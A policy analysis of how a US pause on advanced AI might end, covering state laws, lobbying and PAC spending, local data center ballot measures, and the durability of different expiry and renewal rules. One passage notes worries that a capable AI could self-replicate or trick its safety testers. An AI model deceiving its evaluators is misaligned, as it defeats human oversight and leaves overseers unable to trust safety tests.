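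Safety advocates therefore changed the default in three large states against a richer opponent. All three had a Democratic governor and legislature, and none had an equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, endorsed the California bill, so the industry wasn't united against it. The bills also became weaker before reaching the governor, at least in California and New York. These laws require disclosure but let companies keep training models, so they are only modest evidence that advocates could win a vote for a pause.

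No comparable bill has passed Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has 11 cosponsors from both parties. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would amount to a pause for one developer. Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence is also pending.

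Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if every Democrat supported a pause, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. A spokesman for the industry's main political committee said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

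The new majority has already changed the bargaining. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, and Obernolte, her Republican partner, hasn't agreed to the changes. Industry wanted a federal law largely because it would replace the state ones. If the new version advances, companies may prefer to have no federal law.

A more immediate test is the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Members of both parties want it to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding restrictions. The administration can currently license such sales, so supporters of limits have to win a vote to change that. In 2025 the industry's allies failed to get their own provision into the annual defense bill.

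### What companies spent on lobbying

Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns for limits on money in politics. They spent about 10 percent less in the first half of 2025.

The companies that build the most capable models account for a small part of this, but their spending is growing quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million in the first half of the year. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that in the third quarter Anthropic spent another $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million. Over nine months, Anthropic spent about $5.6 million and OpenAI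 about $3.8 million.

The $7.5 million in that article's title is a watchdog group's estimate of the three companies' lobbying spending in the third quarter, but their own filings add up to $5.8 million. Nvidia reports under a different accounting rule from the other two, so neither total combines exactly comparable figures.

Lobbying firms collected far more than these companies spent. They reported almost $130 million in income from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The clients for this work included many companies outside the AI industry.

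Not all of this money should be counted as opposition to safety rules. Companies report what they lobbied on but not which outcome they wanted. Apple spent a record $3.1 million in the third quarter, lobbying on subjects that included tariffs and age checks in app stores, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Anthropic's filing covered chip export controls, children's online safety and who should pay for data centers' electricity. An AI company may want stricter rules on some of these subjects.

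### How AI-funded candidates fared in the midterms

Election spending was larger and more evenly divided. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half of the $80 million Public First's political arm had raised came from Anthropic.

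The results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

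The industry network's success rate was higher, at 85 percent against 59, but Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most expensive loss was Senator Darline Graham's in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee had spent $4.8 million on her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

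Public First's record is just as hard to interpret. The winning candidates it supported included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on the California and Colorado AI laws, but Democrats in general had a very good year. Several of the Republicans it supported lost.

Neither network tried hard to decide the general election. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, cited The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. A few days before the election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

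The Bores race was the clearest contest between Leading the Future and Public First. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Public First then spent nearly twice as much to help him, but he lost the primary in June. Counter-mobilization of this kind weakens the correlation between spending and outcomes. The race also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and the network's only named Democratic donor cut his ties to it in October.

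Winning candidates may not vote as their donors hope. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

Donations may still have persuaded lawmakers to listen to the industry, which can be enough for a company that only needs to stop a bill. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thought members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's money. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

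### How many local data center measures passed

Voters had a more direct say over data centers. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in ten states on November 3. In 40 of them, voters favored limits. In the other, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected an extra review for large industrial projects.

Other totals differ mostly because they cover a different period or were published before counting ended. Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a tally by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, in which supporters of limits won 46 of the 47 measures decided in 2026. The extra six were probably votes held earlier in the year. One was in Monterey Park, California, where 86 percent of voters approved a ban in June (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

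The best-supported count for November 3 is 40 approvals out of 41 measures. The lower figure of 33 in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) dates from just after the polls closed. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* also reported 33 approvals, but out of 45 measures, with six more heading for approval. The 44 approvals in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) would fit the list of 45 if every measure except Harwood's passed. Some trackers use a broader definition of a data center measure.

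Not all 40 measures were bans. Many capped power use, typically at 25 megawatts, and some imposed a halt of only 180 days. Others required voters to approve large projects. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Until the ban expires, companies that want to build such data centers carry the burden of overturning it.

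The places that voted on the measures were small, with an average of roughly 6,000 votes per measure. In total, about 266,000 people voted, 77 percent of them for limits, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*.

Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the projects, claimed that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). That estimate needs independent support, but even if the true ratio was only 10 to 1, the side that spent far more lost almost everywhere. Residents also had to change the default to win. The ballot probably helped, because more than half the measures came from citizens' petitions, and a council that favored a project couldn't keep a qualified measure from a vote. Supporters of a pause have no equivalent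 way to force a vote in Congress.

Developers can also move to another town. Data center capacity under construction in the United States grew by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026). Limits may even help the owners of existing data centers, who will face fewer new competitors. A restriction can give some businesses a reason to defend it, as the oil export ban did for refiners.

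### How temporary halts on data centers end

By September 10, 2026, 632 local governments had paused data center projects without a public vote, according to *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026), a count from a company that sells information on local government meetings. Many of these halts last a year or less. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, and three Indiana counties suspended development the same year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

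Enough of these halts have reached their end dates to calculate a useful renewal rate, but nobody seems to have published one, and local governments have no central system for reporting their decisions. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a halt in 2025 and later extended it until June 2026, but a single case doesn't show how common extensions are.

Councils often adopt a short halt to gain time to write zoning rules, so halts may well end most often when permanent rules replace them. If so, a simple count of renewals would understate how durable the halts were. For example, a town that let its moratorium lapse after adopting a strict power cap would have kept much of what supporters wanted.

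Statewide pauses have been harder to enact. At least 14 states had considered one by June 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, which would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under way. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June, and the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* reported later that month that Governor Hochul had not yet signed it.

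Governors can sometimes act alone. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid approvals for data centers, and in September he extended the pause to state permits. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, wants a broader moratorium until the state passes laws to protect residents. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. Most candidates who favored a pause said it would last until new rules were ready. A governor who can impose a pause by order can usually end it the same way, so the industry would not need to win a vote in the legislature.

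### Companies on more than one side

The table of fights shows the industry as one side, but in September 2026 some of its leaders disagreed about whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies and governments to slow the advance of the most capable systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

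OpenAI's chief executive endorsed a slower pace in the same year that its president gave $25 million to a network fighting strict regulation. Anthropic was funding that network's main opponent. Because the industry was divided, adding up all its money would overstate what opponents of a pause could spend if Congress considered one.

But these divisions might not last through a real pause. Amodei and Altman endorsed a slower pace that companies would help shape, and neither committed to supporting a legal ban that only Congress could lift. A company might also favor a pause while it was ahead, then oppose it once the pause reduced its revenue.

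Trump rejected limits on AI that month. On September 29, six companies signed a legally unenforceable agreement with him to regulate themselves through internal controls and outside audits. But in June, his administration had used export controls to halt the release of Fable, an Anthropic model, over cybersecurity concerns. A president who opposes a legislated pause can still impose one on a single company, and Congress doesn't have to vote to start or end it.

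## Which side each ending rule forces to act

Congress renewed the offshore drilling ban for decades because it was in a spending bill, and repealed the oil export ban as part of a spending deal. How long a law lasts therefore depends on who has to act to change the default, where they have to act and how many votes they need, as well as on whether the law has an end date. The table compares six ways a federal AI pause could end, the last three of which are mixed forms.

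| Ending rule | Who must act | Where, and by what threshold | When | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, with renewal in a bill of its own | Supporters | Congress, with 60 senators and the president | Before the date | Leaders never schedule a vote |
| Standing pause | Opponents | Congress, with 60 senators and the president | At any time | Its terms go out of date, or supporters trade it away |
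| Ends when a new department issues rules | Those who want it to end | Congress for money, 51 senators for a secretary, then the department | Once the department is ready | The rules come very late or are very weak |
| Expiry date that a spending bill can move | Whoever dislikes the leaders' draft | Spending committees and party leaders | Usually every year | Leaders drop the extension |
| Fixed expiry with a guaranteed vote on renewal | Supporters | Congress, with a simple majority in each chamber and the president | Before the date | The president vetoes the renewal |
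| Automatic extension unless scientists report that conditions are met | Those who want it to end | A scientific body, by its own voting rule | At each review | The scientists can't agree, or a president picks ones who will |

### The same pause under different governments

Suppose 52 senators and a narrow majority of the House want to keep a pause, everyone else wants to end it, and nobody will compromise. The first two columns of results below are for this divided Congress. In the last column, 62 senators and 270 of the 435 representatives want to lift the pause, and the president agrees.

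| Ending rule | Supportive president, divided Congress | Hostile president, divided Congress | Clear majority for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry, own bill | Lapses | Lapses | Lapses |
| Standing pause | Continues | Continues, if the president enforces it | Ends |
| Department issues rules | Ends about when the president chooses | Probably ends within a few years, under weak rules | Ends |
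| Date in a spending bill | Probably continues | Depends on who gives way over a shutdown | Lapses |
| Guaranteed vote on renewal | Continues | Lapses after a veto | Lapses |
| Scientific report | Continues until the report | Depends on who appoints the scientists | Ends by repeal |

If the president in the last column supported the pause, a standing pause would survive, because 62 senators and 270 representatives are too few to override a veto. A pause with a fixed expiry date would still lapse.

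A hostile president could also leave a standing pause in force but stop enforcing it. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The law took effect in January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. But over the next year President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, and Americans kept using the app.

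AI companies might be more cautious if violations were crimes, as they would be under the Sanders and Casar bill. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to file charges, so the next administration could prosecute violations that this one had allowed. But a company that expected to gain an enormous lead might risk prosecution under any ending rule.

### Who would want the new department built

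In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, the policy researcher David Manheim proposed a pause that would last only until governments had set up an agency to monitor the most capable models, according to *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The Sanders and Casar bill sets a similar condition, but news reports describe it differently. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that a new department must be "fully staffed" and have written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the department's establishment and its rules, but no staffing requirement.

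The difference could add years to the pause. Large federal agencies nearly always have vacancies, so a department might never literally be fully staffed. A clearer law would list the required posts and rules and name an official to certify that they were in place.

Once it had money and a confirmed secretary, the department would have to propose rules, take public comments and publish final versions. Companies would also need a federal charter to build advanced AI, Scripps News reports, so a department that issued rules but no charters could keep the pause going in practice.

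These steps would reverse the usual politics of regulation. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any director for the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress weakened the agency. The bureau couldn't use some of its powers without a director, which helped some of the lenders it was supposed to regulate. Under a conditional pause, a vacancy would hurt AI companies, because they couldn't resume development until the department was ready. The industry's allies would want a secretary confirmed quickly, while supporters of the pause could gain from leaving the post empty.

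Delay would also be risky for the pause's supporters. Suppose they value a working regulator at 100 points and two more years of pause at 30. If they help build the department now, they get 100. If they stall for two years and still get the department, they get 130, but there might be a 25 percent chance that Congress scraps both the pause and the department first. Stalling would then be worth 0.75 × 130, or 97.5 points on average, slightly less than helping now. It would be worth 117 points if the chance of repeal were 10 percent, and about 85 if it were 35 percent.

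So supporters who feel secure have a reason to stall, and those who expect to lose power have a reason to build the department while they can. Stalling would probably also raise the chance of repeal, because companies that couldn't satisfy the condition would turn to Congress, as the nuclear industry turned to state legislatures when no waste site opened.

Some evidence suggests that a condition of this kind can get rules written. In 1984, Congress set a series of deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to write standards for treating hazardous waste. If the agency missed the last deadline, in May 1990, companies could no longer bury the remaining types of waste at all. This gave companies a strong reason to want the rules finished, and the agency issued the last ones that month. But the agency already had staff and a confirmed leader, and the ban had not yet begun, so an AI department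 would probably take longer.

The closest example of a research pause with a similar condition lasted more than three years. In October 2014, the Obama administration stopped funding certain experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, until it had a policy for reviewing them. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, almost a year into Trump's first term, when the policy was ready. Congress didn't have to vote on it. But the pause affected only about 20 projects at first, and no large industry was losing money during it.

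### How a president could hurry or stall the rules

A president who opposed AI regulation would have to build a regulator to end a conditional pause without Congress. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. A president with these views would probably try to open a small department and have it approve almost everything.

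If 52 senators supported the pause, they could resist by rejecting every nominee for secretary, since confirmation takes a simple majority. The president might then try to appoint an acting secretary. The main federal law on acting officials applies when someone dies, resigns or otherwise can't serve, so it may not cover a new post that nobody has held. A bill's drafters could settle this by specifying who leads the department until the first secretary is confirmed.

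Weak rules could also fail in court. Agencies have to explain their decisions and respond to serious objections, and safety groups could sue if the department ignored evidence of danger. If a judge struck down the rules, it would be unclear whether the pause resumed. Legislators should settle this in the law, because companies might already have spent billions of dollars on training.

One of the industry's usual tools against regulation is the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a new federal rule if the president signs. The agency then can't issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. If companies persuaded Congress to cancel safety rules they found too strict, they might also undo the condition that had ended the pause. They would do better to ask for a law that lifted the pause directly, but 41 senators could block that.

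A supportive president could stall by proposing very ambitious rules, ordering more studies or leaving jobs unfilled. Companies could sue over unreasonable delay, but judges are reluctant to manage an agency's schedule, and even a legal deadline may not help. In 2010, Congress gave financial regulators nine months to write rules on bankers' bonuses, and they still hadn't finished in 2025.

A conditional pause therefore gives the president more control over when it ends than any other design. Supporters of a pause should prefer this design if they expect to hold the White House until the rules are finished. If they expect to lose it sooner, a standing pause would be safer. They could still create the department in the same law, as long as its opening didn't end the pause.

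### Guaranteed votes and scientific reports

An expiring pause would be easier to renew if the law guaranteed a vote. The law could limit debate on a renewal bill, so that 41 senators couldn't block it, and require committees to release the bill by a set date. Party leaders then couldn't end the pause by refusing to schedule a vote.

Congress has used this method for trade sanctions. In 2003, it banned imports from Burma for one year and created a fast procedure for renewing the ban annually. Congress renewed it every year through 2012, then let it lapse in 2013 after Burma's government began political reforms. The procedure worked well, but few American businesses depended on Burmese goods, so we don't know whether Congress would keep renewing a ban that a rich industry opposed.

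A guaranteed vote wouldn't prevent a veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't change people's legal rights by a vote that bypasses the president. That ruling also rules out a federal copy of California's nuclear procedure, which lets either house of the legislature reject a finding that would end the state's limit. With 52 supporters in the Senate, a guaranteed vote would therefore save an expiring pause only if the president supported it.

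Drafters could instead guarantee a vote on lifting a standing pause. If 51 senators could pass the repeal, the pause's supporters would lose most of its protection. The base closure laws protected lists of bases to close more strongly, because opponents of a list also had to overcome a likely veto. A guaranteed vote helps whichever side has a simple majority and the president's support.

The other mixed form would extend the pause automatically unless a scientific body reported that certain conditions were met. Several advocates have wanted the end of a pause to depend on scientific agreement. One essay listed in *AI pause debate*, an index of the 2023 contributions, called for a global stop until there was consensus that AI didn't threaten human survival. This rule would turn that general idea into a vote by named people. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a board of experts, but they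 describe its role as giving advice, and their summary doesn't give it a vote on ending the pause.

The fight would then be over who sat on the body. If it had nine members with staggered six-year terms, a president would fill about six seats in four years. If reporting that the conditions were met took six votes, those appointees would be enough to end the pause by the end of one term. If scientific academies chose the members, a president would have less control, but courts might object to private organizations deciding when a federal ban ends.

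The members might also be unable to tell whether the systems are safe. As Astral Codex Ten notes, regulators could test whether a model can hack computers or spread copies of itself, but people who worry about deceptive AI expect a sufficiently capable system to trick its testers. A body that took this possibility seriously might never vote to end the pause, even if every member was honest and the systems were safe. A better condition would describe evidence that researchers could realistically produce, and require the body to vote by a set date.

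### Whether a standing pause would ever end

During the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that supporters of a short, well-planned pause might be unable to end it. Astral Codex Ten summarizes his examples, which include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, various bans on genetic engineering, and regulators that became so strict that the activity they regulated nearly stopped. He considered this a strong argument against most kinds of pause, though he was open to a licensing system.

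An expiry date wouldn't fully answer Barnett, because a temporary halt can give opponents time to win a permanent one. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended operations at its oldest nuclear plants for three months. That summer, parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear plants by 2022, and the last shut in April 2023.

But his examples are less convincing for a technology as valuable as AI. Countries that stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground could still test them underground, and few companies expected to make much money from human cloning. The oil export ban and Prohibition are closer to an AI pause in how much they cost businesses, and legislators eventually repealed both.

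In his reply, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, Manheim accepted that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he didn't believe that a policy "agreed to be irrelevant" would stay in force indefinitely. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a policy can stay in force without general agreement that it is still useful. In the United States Senate, keeping a standing pause takes only 41 senators who think it still matters or who want something in exchange for lifting it.

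At the repeal rates estimated earlier, 10 to 35 percent in each two-year Congress, an AI pause would have a 12 to 59 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 1 to 35 percent chance of lasting twenty. This assumes that the chance of repeal stays constant, which it probably wouldn't as AI became more valuable or the old rules went out of date. Even so, a pause could realistically outlast its purpose by several years.

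Technical progress could make a standing pause unenforceable before Congress ended it. Chips improve and training methods become more efficient, so people could eventually train dangerous models on ordinary computers that no government could monitor. Most participants in the 2023 debate thought a pause would have to be temporary for this reason, according to Astral Codex Ten. A forecasting tool used there predicted transformative AI around 2040, and even drastic limits on computing power delayed the predicted date only to 2070.

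Lifting a pause after many years would be risky because developers could use the hardware improvements accumulated in that time, called a compute overhang, to improve their models in one large jump instead of gradually. Supporters of a pause might then keep it partly because they feared that jump. An agency that raised the permitted limit in small steps would handle this better than a fixed end date or a single repeal vote, which is a good argument for combining a pause with licensing.

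People also disagree about what a pause should achieve. *Deconfusing pauses* distinguishes a long-term moratorium from slowing development to gain time for safety research or new institutions. A pause meant to gain time has failed if it never ends, but a clause that makes the pause hard to lift is useful if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for as long as possible.

### What an expiry date is worth

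The best case for an expiry clause is that the first version of a pause could be badly designed. Leicht made this point in *Press Play To Continue*, shortly after Sanders introduced the data center bill in 2026, although he didn't discuss ending rules. He expects any pause that could pass to depend on a broad coalition worried about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Groups concerned about catastrophic risk would be among its weaker members, so they might get a pause on data centers without the export limits or restrictions on internal development they also wanted.

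Leicht thinks a pause by the United States alone would be worse than no pause. Computing power, investment and researchers could move to other countries, possibly ones with less democratic control over AI. Congress would be under pressure to pass the simple domestic bill before an election and leave the treaty for later.

If he is right, the ending rule matters more than its supporters may expect. A badly designed standing pause would still have at least some of the coalition behind it, and 41 senators could block a repeal. An expiry date would give Congress a scheduled chance to fix the design or let the pause end. This helps only if members revise the law, and in 2006 they renewed the Voting Rights Act without updating its outdated coverage formula.

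Groups that disagreed about much else stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws, and Leicht argues that they succeeded partly because it is easier to unite people against a bill than behind one. The same coalition might do well at protecting a standing pause from repeal. But to renew an expiring pause, its members would have to agree on the terms again, and some would probably ask for changes the others disliked.

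A fixed date might also come at the wrong time. One proposal in the 2023 debate was to pause just before AI became dangerous, for as long as responsible developers could without losing their lead. If a rival was two years behind, the pause should last slightly less than two years. But nobody could know the size of that lead when lawmakers wrote the law. Companies would know the expiry date, however, and could buy chips and prepare code to start training the next morning. They might spend much of a six-month pause on work they would have done anyway.

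### Whether a more durable pause is less likely to pass

Some members of Congress would probably vote for a temporary pause but not a permanent one, as Dziuda and Loeper's model predicts. In May 1994, the House approved the assault weapons ban by 216 votes to 214. The ban had a ten-year limit, which later ended it, but if that limit persuaded even one of the 216 members, the ban would have failed without it. In 2001, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to reassure worried members, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date can therefore win votes for a law without ending most of it later. However, security agencies wanted the surveillance powers to continue, whereas AI companies would want a pause to lapse.

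An expiry date wouldn't win everyone over. The proposed bar on state AI laws failed in 2025 even after it was shortened from ten years to five. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman dismissed the data center moratorium as "idiocy" and "China First", according to Leicht, and such objections would also apply to a short pause. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which favors action on superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted what he called a more measured approach, Roll Call reported. He might find a temporary pause easier to support, but he didn't mention the length of the pause.

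A rough calculation shows how much an expiry clause would have to improve a pause's chance of passing. Suppose a standing pause has a 10 percent chance of passing and, once in force, a 25 percent chance of repeal in each Congress. If passed, it would last about eight years on average. The table shows the chance of passing that other versions would need to produce the same expected number of years of pause.

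| Version | Assumed renewal rate | Average length if it passes | Chance of passing needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pause | none needed | 8 years | 10% |
| Two-year term, renewed in its own bill | 30% | 2.9 years | 28% |
| Four-year term, renewed in its own bill | 30% | 5.7 years | 14% |
| One-year term, renewed in a spending bill | 90% | 10 years | 8% |

To be worth having, a two-year expiry clause would have to nearly triple the pause's chance of passing, which seems like a lot to expect from one clause. A four-year clause would have to raise it by less than half, which is more plausible. The spending bill version could be worth having even if it were slightly less likely to pass, but only while the president and congressional leaders accepted it.

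The table leaves out early repeal of the expiring versions, which would make them somewhat worse. It also counts every year of pause as equally valuable. If the next three years are much more dangerous than the following ten, supporters should care more about passing something soon than about making it last. If they think safety research will take decades, they should accept a lower chance of passing for a longer pause.

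Supporters could also ask for a long term with a guaranteed renewal vote and, if they had to compromise, give up the guarantee before shortening the term. An eight-year term would almost always put the first deadline under a different president from the one who signed the bill. But that president could as easily be more hostile as more supportive, so a longer term mainly gives the department and the pause's other defenders time to become established.

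### How an international pause would end

Roll Call reported that Casar said some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Scripps News reports that he compared this to the arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The summary from Sanders and Casar doesn't specify how long an agreement should last or how a country could leave it.

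Arms treaties have used several of the same ending rules as domestic laws. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had no end date, but either side could withdraw with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2019. New START, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years. That extension ended in February 2026. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. They chose the indefinite extension in 1995, but any member can still withdraw with three months' notice.

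If a treaty pause includes a right of withdrawal, one government can end the pause in its own country, which would take 60 senators under a standing domestic pause. The United States needs 67 senators to approve a treaty, but presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. Leicht argues that even one country refusing to join an AI treaty could become the new center of development, and a country that withdrew could do the same.

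Stricter enforcement might discourage countries from leaving, but it has risks. Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), opposed even a successful global pause because she thought the government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Astral Codex Ten considers tyranny unlikely and thinks a treaty would more likely go unsigned or fail to work.

If the United States left an AI treaty, a domestic pause that Congress had passed to carry it out would stay in force unless that law said otherwise, but it might lose some support. The findings in the U.S. Senate's data center bill cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei as willing to support a pause or slowdown if other countries joined in. Drafters could have the domestic pause end automatically when a major country withdrew, but this would let a foreign government lift an American law. They could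 instead guarantee a prompt vote after a withdrawal, which would leave the decision with Congress and the president.
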